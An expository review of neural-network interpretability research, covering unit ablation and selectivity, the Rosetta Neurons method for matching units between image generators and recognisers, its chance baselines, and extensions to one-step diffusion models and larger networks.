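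Another objection is that forcing a unit to a fixed value may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so that the damage reflects the unusual state rather than the unit's function. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, warn that clamping a unit to a very unlikely value would probably harm performance drastically. In a small image classifier, they found that setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their average activation, even though the average might seem more neutral.

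For many recognisers, zero is an ordinary value, because a unit outputs zero wherever its weighted sum is negative. The random removals in the artifact experiment also suggest that zeroing 20 units does little harm. The objection applies more strongly to insertion. During training, 20 door units never all have high values in the middle of the sky, so the missing door may show how the generator handles a strange input rather than that it has learned where doors belong. The doors that appear on buildings are better evidence, because they fit their surroundings in ways that the researchers did not specify.

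### Do selective units matter for performance?

Morcos and colleagues raised a broader doubt about whether units with a clear preference deserve special attention. They measured how strongly each unit favours one of the classifier's categories:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here *μ*ₘₐₓ is the unit's average activation for the category that activates it most, and *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ is its average for all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every category and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The researchers then removed units one at a time from three classifiers. Highly selective units were no more important than others. In a network trained on small photographs, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was negative, at −0.43, mostly because of the early layers. The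 researchers concluded that studying a network through its most selective units could be misleading.

Zhou and colleagues replied that overall accuracy does not show what a unit does. One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy over 365 scene categories from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points.

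Picking the worst of 365 scenes will produce some large drops in accuracy by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units. Removing a mixture lowered accuracy on the worst-affected scene less than removing a single unit did. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but found that removing more selective units causes larger drops on the scene most affected.

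They also tested whether a unit's label predicts its role in a different network. Using units from three copies of AlexNet, they trained a simple model to predict which scene a unit's removal would hurt most, based on how well the unit matched each dissection concept. They then tested the model on units from two other copies, trained from different random starting weights, and it picked the right scene out of 365 38.7% of the time. Labels therefore help predict roles, at least among networks of the same design trained on the same photographs.

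The index that Morcos and colleagues used measures a unit's selectivity for a category of image, whereas dissection measures how well the unit matches a feature, such as trees. Suppose a tree unit has an average activation of 2 for forest scenes and 1 for all other scenes, many of which also contain trees. Its selectivity is only one third, even if it marks every tree perfectly. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had not tested selectivity for features, only for categories.

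A network may use selective units without needing them, and ablation cannot settle the second point because it acts on a network that has already learned to rely on its units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead changed the training. They added the average selectivity of all units to the loss, with a weight that could discourage or encourage it:

- In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the original network.
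- In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2%.
- Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the networks had kept the same selectivity in combinations of units, where the penalty would not apply. They searched for the most selective combinations and found that selectivity had fallen there too. This result is about selectivity for categories, and a network with low category selectivity could still have many tree units.

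Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout, switching off a random half of the units in its last convolutional layer at each training step. The resulting network had far fewer units that matched a concept, and removing a single unit reduced accuracy on any one scene much less. Overall accuracy was only 2% lower. A network can therefore recognise scenes almost as well with many fewer object units, so the task alone does not require them.

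Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied why selectivity appears. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it rose sharply during the first pass through the training images and then fell in the early and middle layers. Suppressing it in those layers from the start left the network permanently less accurate, but suppressing it from the second pass onwards had little effect. In the finished network, removing the most selective units did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle layers, but more in the last stage. The ski-resort experiment used the last convolutional layer, where selective units are most likely to matter.

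Morcos and colleagues had found no such link in late layers, but they removed units one at a time, whereas Ranadive and colleagues removed growing groups. The review *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a similar contrast within an earlier study. Selectivity seemed unimportant when the researchers removed single units, but mildly useful when they removed several at once. The review attributes the difference to redundancy.

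### Interventions in newer generators

Switching off units in diffusion models causes similar problems. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) describes an attempt to remove certain concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text. After the researchers switched off all 14 neurons they had identified for "dog", the model could still draw dogs using other neurons. Switching off 23 neurons for "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style but also affected unrelated concepts, because those neurons contributed to them too.

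Many researchers therefore intervene on learned features instead of units. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature that can involve many units. *SAeUron* (2025) removes a concept from Stable Diffusion's pictures by multiplying the matching features by a negative number. The objection about unnatural states is stronger here, because this pushes the activations in the opposite direction instead of only switching the features off.

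Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, tested when during generation such features have an effect. They tried to confine ten kinds of object, such as dogs and books, to a chosen quarter of the picture by strengthening the object's features there and weakening them elsewhere. The object ended up in that quarter 80% of the time when they intervened at the start of generation, 35% when they intervened halfway through, and 23%, about chance level, when they intervened at the end.

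Over the same period, the features became better at predicting where objects would be in the finished picture. At the last step they predicted the layout best but had no measurable control over it, so choosing when to intervene by correlation with the final image would have picked the wrong step. By contrast, interventions on style, such as making the picture look like a cartoon or a painting, worked best halfway through, when 93% of them moved the picture towards the target style.

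The comparison between steps is not entirely even, because Tinaz and colleagues set the strength of the layout intervention to 4,000 at the start, 400 halfway and 1,000 at the end. They think they needed the large value partly because Stable Diffusion has connections that carry the original information past the layer they altered.

Researchers can also remove other components of diffusion transformers, such as attention heads, which pass information between parts of the image and from the text prompt to the image. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports on a model that draws coloured shapes in positions given by a prompt. Removing one head's attention to the words for the spatial relation cut the share of correct arrangements from 67% to 33%. Removing a different head's attention to the word for the object cut the share of correct shapes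 from 90% to 76%. Other heads made little difference. Single heads in this model have distinct and measurable functions, but they link words to places, and a classifier that takes in only an image has no direct counterpart to them.

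## Matching units across models by their responses

Dissection compares each unit with outlines from a segmentation program, not with units in other networks. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues compared units directly by searching for pairs whose activation maps agree on the same pictures. *Convergent Learning* (2015) had already compared single units across separately trained networks, but *Rosetta Neurons* was the first study to match them between generators and recognisers without human labels.

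### The eight models

The study covers three types of generator and five recognisers:

| Model | Task | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | generates | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN-XL | generates | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN2 | generates | LSUN cats in one version, LSUN horses in another |
| ResNet-50 classifier | recognises | ImageNet, with labels |
| DINO, ResNet-50 version | recognises | ImageNet, without labels |
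| DINO, transformer version | recognises | ImageNet, without labels |
| MAE | recognises | ImageNet, without labels |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | recognises | pictures with text from the internet |

LSUN is a large collection of photographs sorted by scene or object. Three of the recognisers are ResNet-50s, convolutional networks with 50 layers, but they were trained in different ways, so a match among them cannot come from a shared training task.

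Six of the eight model types learned from ImageNet, so shared photographs could explain part of any agreement between them. Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) also used features from trained classifiers to train StyleGAN-XL, which links it more directly to discriminative models.

### From activation maps to pairs

The generator makes 1,600 pictures from random inputs while the researchers record the activation map of every unit in every layer. They then feed the pictures to the recogniser and record its maps too. In both networks they use the values after the activation function, which removes or shrinks negative values, because they found that these maps are more distinct.

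Maps from different layers have different sizes, so the researchers enlarge the smaller map of each pair by interpolation. If a generator unit has a map of 8 by 8 values and a recogniser unit has one of 14 by 14, the comparison uses 196 positions per picture, or 313,600 positions in all. Over these positions they compute the Pearson correlation between generator unit *u* and recogniser unit *v*:

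$$r_{uv} = \frac{\sum_{x,p}\big(a_u(x,p)-\bar a_u\big)\big(b_v(x,p)-\bar b_v\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x,p}\big(a_u(x,p)-\bar a_u\big)^2\;\sum_{x,p}\big(b_v(x,p)-\bar b_v\big)^2}}$$

Here *a*ᵤ(*x*,*p*) and *b*ᵥ(*x*,*p*) are the activations of the two units at position *p* of picture *x*, and the bars mark averages over all pictures and positions. The correlation is 1 if the two maps rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Differences in scale don't affect it, so a unit whose values run from 0 to 100 can match one whose values run from 0 to 1.

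Two units correlate highly only if they respond to the same images and at the same locations within them. A trunk unit and a foliage unit would therefore correlate less well, even though dissection may label both "tree".

A unit's matches are the units with the highest values of this correlation, since the paper defines Rosetta Neurons as positively correlated. However, the paper calls the correlation a "distance" and defines a unit's nearest neighbours as the units with the smallest values, which taken literally would pick units that respond in opposite ways. In their 2026 follow-up, Dravid and colleagues call the same quantity a similarity.

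### Keeping mutual nearest neighbours

Every generator unit has a recogniser unit that correlates with it best, even if the correlation is poor. A recogniser unit that is active over most of the foreground might be the best match for hundreds of generator units. The researchers therefore pair a generator unit *u* with a recogniser unit *v* only if *v* is among the *K* recogniser units that correlate best with *u*, and *u* is among the *K* generator units that correlate best with *v*. The 2023 study uses *K* = 5.

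The paper calls such pairs "best buddies", a term from work on finding an object from one picture in another. In *Best-Buddies Similarity* (2016), Oron, Dekel and colleagues treated each picture as a set of points and argued that two points are most likely to be mutual nearest neighbours when both sets come from the same distribution. They proved this for points on a line. They also simulated two sets of points with the same foreground but different backgrounds. Of the points with a mutual partner, 95% were foreground points in one set and 60% in the other, where foreground and background overlapped.

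*Rosetta Neurons* relies on this result to argue that the filter discards noisy matches. The proof assumes that points are drawn independently at random, but units in a trained network are not independent, so the result supports the filter only by analogy.

The filter also depends on rank alone and ignores how strong a correlation is. Suppose that three generator units, G1 to G3, have these correlations with three recogniser units, D1 to D3:

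| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| G2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| G3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

With *K* = 1, each unit has one nearest neighbour. D1 is the nearest neighbour of both G1 and G2, but D1's nearest neighbour is G2, so the filter keeps G2–D1. It also keeps G3–D3, which has a correlation of only 0.31, because G3 and D3 are each other's nearest neighbours. It drops G1–D2, which has a correlation of 0.60, because G1 correlates slightly better with D1.

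Raising *K* to 2 restores G1–D2 and adds G1–D1. It also adds G2–D2, with a correlation of 0.20, because each unit ranks second among the other's three candidates. A larger *K* therefore recovers good matches that narrowly missed ranking first, but also admits some poor ones. A minimum correlation would remove these, but the procedure doesn't include one. In 2026, Dravid and colleagues used *K* = 1 by default and confirmed that larger values give more pairs.

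### Combining five recognisers

The researchers repeat the search for each recogniser and keep only the generator units that have a partner in all of them. Each entry in the resulting list contains one generator unit and one unit from each recogniser.

This step never compares two recognisers with each other, so their units are linked only through the generator unit they both match. If a generator unit correlates at 0.6 with a DINO unit and at 0.6 with an MAE unit, the correlation between the DINO and MAE units could be anything from −0.28 to 1. (The lower limit is 0.6² − (1 − 0.6²), or 0.36 − 0.64.) If both correlations were 0.9, it would have to be at least 0.62. How closely the recognisers' units correlate with each other therefore depends on how strong the matches are, and the main text does not report the correlations for those matches.

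Some entries are near-duplicates, because a network may have several units for the same thing. The researchers group these into clusters by matching the generator with itself, and count each cluster as one concept. Two entries go into the same cluster if their generator units are among each other's five nearest neighbours.

### What the matched units respond to

The procedure typically produced around 50 concepts per dataset. For StyleGAN-XL and BigGAN, which generate images of a chosen ImageNet category, the researchers made separate lists for individual categories, such as churches, espressos and briards (a dog breed). In pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, some matched units responded to the fish and others to the head, hand and shirt of the person holding it. Other units responded to contours, shading and skin tone.

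Dissection has no labels for contours or shading. These matches show that a good part of what the networks share is not about objects.

The published version of *Rosetta Neurons* gives the layer and number of each matched unit for four concepts in StyleGAN2. For the colour red, the generator unit is in layer 9, and its partners in the two transformers, DINO and MAE, are in the first two layers. For the other three concepts, the generator units are in layers 5 and 6, and the transformer units are in layers 6 to 11. This fits the fact that generators and recognisers work in opposite directions, since a generator sets colours late and a recogniser can detect them early. The three ResNet-50 recognisers do not show the pattern, because 11 of their 12 units are in the same layer by the paper's numbering. Four hand-picked concepts are also too few to establish a trend.

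Fifty concepts are a small part of what these networks contain. The MAE encoder in the study is a transformer with 12 layers of 3,072 units each, or 36,864 units in total. Even if every concept included ten of them, more than 98% of the encoder's units would be missing from the list. Much of this gap is due to the strict requirement that a unit match in all five recognisers, and to the narrow range of pictures used for each list, since a unit for car wheels, for example, cannot match anything in pictures of tench.

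The matching uses no human labels, but the researchers named the concepts themselves by looking at the maps for several pictures and judging what the units had in common. They did not ask independent raters to check the names, a step *GAN Dissection* included.

### Reconstructing pictures through matched units

If the paired units really correspond, the recogniser's activations should help control the generator. The researchers tested this with inversion, which searches for the random input *z* that makes a generator reproduce a given picture.

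In their version, the researchers run the picture through the recogniser and record the maps of its matched units. They then adjust *z* step by step so that the partner units in the generator produce similar maps. They maximise *L*ₐ꜀ₜ, the average correlation between paired maps, calculated over the positions in this one picture. A second term keeps *z* within its normal range.

This search does not compare pixels, so the picture can be of a kind the generator has never produced. Given photographs of dogs, a StyleGAN2 trained only on cats produced cats in the same poses. The method also turned sketches and cartoons into realistic pictures with a similar layout. The pose can reach the generator only through the matched units, so these units must encode the positions of parts such as the nose and ears.

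Inversion can also clarify what a single pair represents. The researchers used only one pair in the score and repeated the search from several random starting points. In one case, the example picture suggested that the units responded to a hat, but the new pictures shared the colour red, not hats.

For a numerical test, the researchers added the score to an ordinary inversion method for StyleGAN-XL:

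$$\min_z \;\; L_{\text{rec}}\big(G(z),x\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{reg}}(z) - \beta\,L_{\text{act}}(z,x)$$

Here *L*ᵣₑ꜀ measures how much the generated picture *G*(*z*) differs from the target *x*, *L*ᵣₑ𝓰 is the term that keeps *z* in range, and *α* and *β* set the weights. For *L*ᵣₑ꜀ they used a perceptual loss, computed from a recognition network's activations. They reconstructed 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each category:

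| Method | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual loss only | 13.99 | 0.340 | 0.48 |
| With DINO matches | 15.06 | 0.360 | 0.45 |
| With CLIP matches | 15.20 | 0.362 | 0.44 |
| With matches across all recognisers | 15.42 | 0.365 | 0.46 |

PSNR expresses the mean squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale, so the rise from 13.99 to 15.42 means the error fell by about 28%. The typical error per pixel is still around 17% of the full brightness range, compared with 20% before, so the reconstructions remain rough. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, while LPIPS compares the pictures through a recognition network. On LPIPS, the matches across all recognisers did worse than those with DINO or CLIP alone, possibly because fewer pairs survive when a unit has to match in every recogniser.

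The improvement is evidence that the pairs are not mostly noise, because forcing unrelated units to agree would probably make the reconstruction worse. It does not show that single units are the right level for the comparison, because the researchers did not test randomly chosen pairs or guidance from whole layers of DINO or CLIP. Any additional information about a picture's layout might help a search that tends to get stuck. The researchers suggest a similar explanation, that the matched units guide the generator's early layers and steer the search away from poor solutions.

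### Editing pictures

The researchers also edited generated pictures by changing the maps of matched units. They did not overwrite the units inside the network, because they found that this produced visible flaws in large GANs trained on varied pictures. They instead edited a copy of the maps and then searched for a new *z* whose maps came close to the edited ones. The edits included:

- **Zoom:** they doubled the size of each matched map and kept the central part.
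- **Shift:** they moved each map sideways, by one position in a 4 by 4 map or two in an 8 by 8 map, and filled the gap with zeros.
- **Copy and paste:** they joined half of a map shifted to the left with half of a map shifted to the right, to get two copies of the object.
- **Removal:** they set one or two chosen maps to their lowest value everywhere.

Removal took the beer out of a glass and the food off a plate, and reduced the water in a fountain. Raising the values added foam to an espresso and a tongue to a dog. Each edit took less than five minutes.

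These edits support the interpretation of the generator's units. If a unit were unrelated to beer, we wouldn't expect the beer to disappear when the search lowers that unit's activation. But the edits are weaker causal evidence than ablation. Changing *z* changes every unit in the network, so the beer may disappear because of other units that usually vary with the chosen one, even if the chosen unit is only correlated with beer.

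The edits are also weak evidence for the match. They use the recogniser only to choose which generator units to edit, and the edited maps come from the generator, so an experimenter who chose the same units by dissection would get the same images. Guided inversion is the better test because the recogniser's activations determine the generated image.

### Context and chance

The researchers point to a match in the list for briards that may come from context. The matched units appear to represent the dog's tongue, and in most pictures they are active there. In one picture the tongue is hidden, yet the units in both StyleGAN-XL and DINO are active where it would normally be. They may respond to the area around the mouth, or to a face in which a tongue is likely.

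Adding more networks does not remove this kind of error, because the correlation between two units goes up when both respond to the same misleading context. A match is therefore evidence that two units respond alike, but not that people have named them correctly.

The main text also has no chance baseline, which would be the number of matches the procedure finds between networks with nothing in common. That number would be at least one, because the two units with the highest correlation in the whole table are always mutual nearest neighbours, however low that correlation is.

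The number could be much larger. Suppose that the correlations between *N* generator units and *M* recogniser units were independent random numbers. With *K* = 1, a given entry in the table is the highest in both its row and its column with probability 1/(*N* + *M* − 1), because its row and column contain *N* + *M* − 1 different entries. The expected number of pairs is therefore

$$\frac{NM}{N+M-1}.$$

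For 1,000 units in each network, this gives about 500 pairs. Each generator unit has roughly a one in two chance of having a partner in each recogniser, so requiring a partner in all five would reduce the number of matched generator units to about 31. This number would be higher with *K* = 5.

These figures show that a count such as "around 50 concepts" means little without a baseline, which Dravid and colleagues added in their 2026 follow-up. They are not estimates of how many matches in the study arose by chance, because real correlations are not independent. The better evidence from 2023 is that the matched maps visibly follow the same parts of a picture and can be used to transfer a pose from a dog to a cat.

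The method also limits which networks can be compared. Two recognisers can process the same photograph, but it is hard to make two GANs generate the same picture. The study therefore links GANs to one another only through a recogniser, which brings the same uncertainty as linking two recognisers through a generator. The researchers also tried the method on diffusion models that generate in many steps, but it did not work.

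### Concepts that a generator leaves out

All the pictures come from the generator, so the method cannot match a concept that the generator never draws. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) showed that such gaps affect common objects. The researchers ran a segmentation network on 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 training photographs and compared the area covered by each of 336 kinds of object. A Progressive GAN trained on churches drew too few people, cars and fences. One trained on bedrooms left out many people, cushions, carpets and lamps, and one trained on kitchens drew too few chairs.

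They summarised the differences with a distance that has the same formula as FID but uses the area of each kind of object instead of a recognition network's outputs. For bedroom generators, this distance was 428.4 for the older WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, compared with 5.57 between two random samples of real bedroom photographs. Better generators therefore leave out less, but even StyleGAN drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

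A generator with low totals for an object may still be able to draw it, but do so rarely. Bau and colleagues tested this by trying to reproduce photographs that contained the missing objects. Searching for the right *z* was unreliable in a network with 15 layers, so a failure could have come from the search rather than the generator. They therefore split the generator into early and late layers and searched for activations at the split that would make the late layers produce the photograph. Because the early layers only supply input to the late layers, the full generator can't draw anything that the late layers can't.

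This search was more than 99% accurate on pictures that the generator had made itself, so its failures on photographs probably reflect the generator's limits. The reconstructions left out the missing objects entirely rather than blurring or distorting them. Large human figures, for example, disappeared, and the scene looked as if nobody had been there. The church generator neglected people even though they are more common in its training photographs than some objects it does draw, such as fountains, so rarity does not explain the omissions.

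This means that a recogniser may have a clear unit for people that has no proper match in a church generator. In pictures without people, the unit responds only weakly, to other things. Because the filter works by rank, the unit might even be paired with a generator unit for one of those things. A concept's absence from the list is therefore not evidence that the recogniser lacks it. The gaps also vary with the generator and the category. StyleGAN-XL, for example, does draw the people holding the fish in pictures of tench.

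Using photographs instead of generated pictures would not solve the problem. The comparison requires the generator's activations for each picture, and for a photograph these have to come from inversion, which fails on the objects the generator cannot draw.

Concepts that a generator rarely draws are also hard to match. An object that appears in one picture out of a thousand will turn up once or twice in a sample of 1,600. Some standard scores for the variety of generated pictures can miss such shortages because they count a photograph as covered if any generated picture is similar to it, so a few generated pictures can cover many photographs. *CADMA* (2026) proposes a score that lets each generated picture cover only one photograph. In a simulated test that moved samples from six of seven clusters into the seventh, an older score had an average error of 0.204 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared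 with 0.019 for the new one.

Newer generators have gaps too. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, examined four text-to-image diffusion models, including two versions of Stable Diffusion. They had each model generate pictures from the captions of 10,000 photographs, then compared how strongly 32,000 learned features of the recogniser DINOv2 responded to the photographs and the generated pictures. Features for bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents responded much more weakly to the generated pictures, while those for palm trees and wooden backgrounds responded too strongly. Features that were rare in the photographs tended to show larger differences.

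The differences were similar in the two versions of Stable Diffusion, with a correlation of 0.82 across features. The correlations between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the other two models, PixArt and Kandinsky, were only 0.41 and 0.46. Two studies that match the same recogniser with different generators could therefore find different sets of shared units.

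## Matching in diffusion models and larger networks

The 2023 matching study, *Rosetta Neurons*, used only GANs as generators and reports a failed attempt on many-step diffusion models. In June 2026, three of the four researchers from that study and a new colleague reported matches in one-step diffusion models. They also used these models to measure how the number of shared units changes as networks grow.

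### Why many steps make matching hard

In 2023 the researchers guessed that the noisy image entering each step affects the result more than any single unit does. Units would then mostly enhance or edit what the image already contains, and a unit that generates nothing by itself would be less likely to represent one visible thing.

The guess explains why units might have little control over the picture, but it explains less clearly why they would not correlate with units in a recogniser. Late in the process, the input already contains a recognisable tree under some noise. To remove the noise, the network has to detect the tree, much as a recogniser does. Matching only requires a unit whose activity follows the tree, even if that unit does not help create it.

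Matching is also harder in practice because a unit has a separate activation map at every step, so an experimenter has to choose one step or combine several. Suppose a unit's activation correlates perfectly with trees in one step out of four, and varies just as much but at random in the other three. Its average over the four steps would correlate with trees at only 0.5.

*DiT2MoE* (2026) measured how much individual neurons in Qwen-Image-2512, a text-to-image diffusion transformer, contribute at each step of a four-step process. Some neurons' contributions changed substantially with the noise level. These neurons were selected for their pronounced changes, so we can't infer from them how common such neurons are. A neuron's contribution could also change without any change in what it responds to.

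Other components change less from step to step. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (2024) scored how relevant each cross-attention head of a diffusion model is to 34 visual concepts, at each of 50 denoising steps. The resulting 1,700 sets of scores formed clear groups by concept but not by step. These heads connect the image to the text prompt, though, and a unit inside a layer may behave differently.

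Many-step diffusion models also contain activity tied to particular subjects and objects. *Cones* (2023) used gradients to find small sets of "concept neurons" for a given subject in a diffusion model, and combining the sets for several subjects produced pictures containing all of them. Tinaz and colleagues used learned features from the first step to predict roughly which objects would appear where. Neither study compared these neurons or features with those of a recognition model, but the results make it unlikely that the 2023 matching attempt failed because diffusion models lack the relevant information.

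### Matching one-step generators

Dravid and colleagues avoided having to choose a denoising step by using diffusion transformers that generate an image in a single pass. The smaller generators are versions of pMF, the pixel model from *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows*, and the larger ones come from the Sana and Flux.2 families.

The recognisers come from three families that learn in different ways. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP and learns from pictures with text, DINOv2 is a successor to DINO, and Pixio learns from pixels, as MAE does. The models range from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, and each generator was paired with recognisers of similar size. In the largest OpenCLIP pairing, for example, the generator has 4 billion parameters and the encoder has 4.4 billion.

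The matching works as it did in 2023, except that *K* is 1 instead of 5 and the sample is 50,000 generated pictures instead of 1,600. If each picture has 16 by 16 patches, the sample has 12.8 million positions at which to compare two units. Two networks with 36,864 units each have about 1.4 billion possible pairs, so the program calculates the correlations in blocks and keeps only the best candidates for each unit. This takes about half an hour on eight GPUs for the smallest models.

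To check that 50,000 pictures were enough, the researchers matched the smallest pMF with the smallest OpenCLIP encoder on increasingly large samples, starting from a single picture. By 50,000, the number of matches had levelled off, and most pairs stayed the same from one sample size to the next.

A one-step model starts from pure noise, so its input contains no picture that could outweigh the units. The success therefore fits the 2023 guess but doesn't confirm it, because the new study also used different networks and many more pictures. A cleaner test would take one trained model that can run in either one step or many, and match it with the same recogniser in each mode.

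The perceptual loss used to train pMF may also contribute to the matches. Repeating the matching with a pMF trained without that loss would show how much of the agreement remains.

### More matches, but a smaller share

Larger networks had more matched units, but the number of matches grew more slowly than the number of units. If *N* is the number of units and *R* the number with a match, the relation was roughly a power law:

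$$R \propto N^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

If *α* = 0.6 and a network has fifteen times as many units, the number of matches grows by a factor of 15^0.6, or about five, so the share of units with a match falls to about a third of its original value. If 3,000 of 37,000 units had a match in the small network, about 15,000 of 555,000 would in the large one, and the share would fall from 8% to less than 3%. With *α* = 0.5, the share would fall to about a quarter of its original value, and with *α* = 0.7, to just under half.

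In a transformer, the number of feed-forward units is proportional to the number of layers times their width, while the number of weights is proportional to the number of layers times the width squared. Doubling both depth and width therefore gives four times the units and eight times the weights. The models in the study range from 80 million to 5 billion parameters, a factor of about 60, which corresponds to roughly fifteen times the units if depth and width grow together.

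Larger networks thus have more matching units in total, but these make up a smaller share of all their units, so a unit picked at random is less likely to have a counterpart. The higher total suggests that there are many more shared features to find than the 50 or so concepts reported in 2023.

Each curve has only three to five model sizes, which is few for establishing a power law. A curve that gradually flattens could fit about as well and would give very different predictions for larger models. The generators at the upper end also belong to different families from pMF, so they differ in design and training data as well as size, and those differences could explain part of the trend. The choice of *K* seems less important, since Dravid and colleagues found a similar trend when they accepted matches beyond the single best one.

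They also found sublinear power laws when they matched language models of up to 30 billion parameters with one another. Those models all learn to predict text, so this kind of growth is not specific to networks with opposite tasks. To measure how much the difference between generating and recognising images reduces the number of matches, one would have to compare generator–recogniser pairs with pairs of recognisers of the same size.

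### Could the matches be chance?

The new study adds two chance baselines, which the 2023 study lacked. For the first, Dravid and colleagues ran the same procedure on untrained networks of different sizes. Some matches would appear without any learning, because a larger network offers more candidates and even an untrained network's random weights pass some information about the picture from layer to layer. The researchers concluded that neither the architecture nor the larger number of candidates accounts for the trend.

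The second baseline used the trained networks but shuffled the positions in one of them before calculating the correlations. One network's response to a dog's nose might then be paired with the other's response to a patch of sky in a different picture. Each unit keeps the same set of values, but the paired values no longer come from the same inputs. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and their number did not grow systematically with network size.

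That is far below what independent random correlations would produce. For two networks with 36,864 units each, the formula *NM*/(*N* + *M* − 1) gives more than 18,000 pairs. But correlations in real networks are not independent. A few units are probably the best match for many others, and each can pair with only one of them. The shuffled networks are therefore the better baseline, and comparison with them makes it very unlikely that most of the matches are accidental.

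However, the shuffle moves individual positions, so it removes both the shared content and any link between a unit's activity and location in the picture. Two units that are both active along the edges of every picture would match in the real data but not in the shuffled data, even though they have no object or texture in common. Shuffling whole pictures while leaving each map intact would be a stricter control, because matches based only on location would remain after the shuffle.

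Another concern is that the recognisers are run on generated images, which may differ from the photographs they were trained on. Nobody can test this directly on a generator, because it has no activations for a photograph. Dravid and colleagues instead matched two recognisers, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, once on real images and once on generated ones. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated ones gave about 93% as many matches as the real ones. The number of matches found in both sets, divided by the number found in either, was about 0.8.

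For every 100 matches found with photographs, about 14 are lost with generated pictures and 7 new ones appear, for a total of 93. The effect is modest, but the test used only the smaller encoders. It also can't detect features that the generator handles differently in pictures unlike those it usually makes.

### Do matched units become more selective?

According to Dravid and colleagues, matched units become more monosemantic as networks grow and the rest less so, which they call the neuron polarization effect. Their main evidence for image models comes from using GPT-5.4 as a judge.

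For each model size, the researchers sampled five groups of 100 matched units and five groups of 100 unmatched ones. They ranked the 50,000 pictures by each unit's average activation over all positions, and GPT-5.4 judged from the top 20 whether the unit responded to a single visual feature, which could be an object, texture, shape or abstract concept. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models, the share of units judged to respond to a single feature rose with model size for matched units and fell for unmatched ones. In one test, the gap between matched and unmatched units stayed about the same when the researchers varied the number of top pictures between 2 and 50.

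The judge, GPT-5.4, was tested on 100 randomly chosen units from the smallest OpenCLIP encoder, and the test was repeated with four more samples. For each unit, GPT-5.4 was shown the top 20 pictures, then ten new ones without activation maps. Five of these were the next most activating pictures, and five came at random from the half that activated the unit least. GPT-5.4 sorted 79% of the new pictures correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, it found about 3.5 of the five activating pictures per unit and wrongly chose about 0.5 of the other five.

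This result shows that GPT-5.4 can identify some of what activates a unit, but not that its judgments about monosemanticity are correct. If a unit responds to both trees and ovens, a judge that identifies both will predict the new pictures well, but could still be wrong about whether the two count as one concept. The test is also fairly easy because it leaves out pictures that activate the unit moderately, which matter most to Gale and colleagues' objection.

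Ranking images by average activation may also distort the judgments. A unit that responds strongly to a dog's nose is active in only a few patches, so an image with weak activity everywhere could rank above one with a clear nose.

As a second measure, Dravid and colleagues calculated the excess kurtosis of each unit's values before the activation function:

$$\text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

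Here *μ* is the unit's mean and *σ* its standard deviation. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a normal distribution and high for a unit that usually stays near its mean but occasionally moves far from it. A unit that is on at 1% of positions and off elsewhere has an excess kurtosis of 95, and one on at 10% of positions has about 5. In OpenCLIP, average excess kurtosis rose with model size for matched units and stayed near zero or fell slightly for the others.

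Kurtosis doesn't require a judge, but it measures how rare a response is, and a rare response can have several causes. A unit that is on for trees at 0.5% of positions and for ovens at another 0.5% also has a kurtosis of 95. The two measures have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than either alone.

The matching procedure itself causes some of the difference between matched and unmatched units. A unit that responds to both trees and dogs' noses can match well only if the other network has a unit for the same mixture, so units with a single meaning are more likely to match. This would explain a gap at any one network size, but it would not by itself make the gap widen as networks grow.

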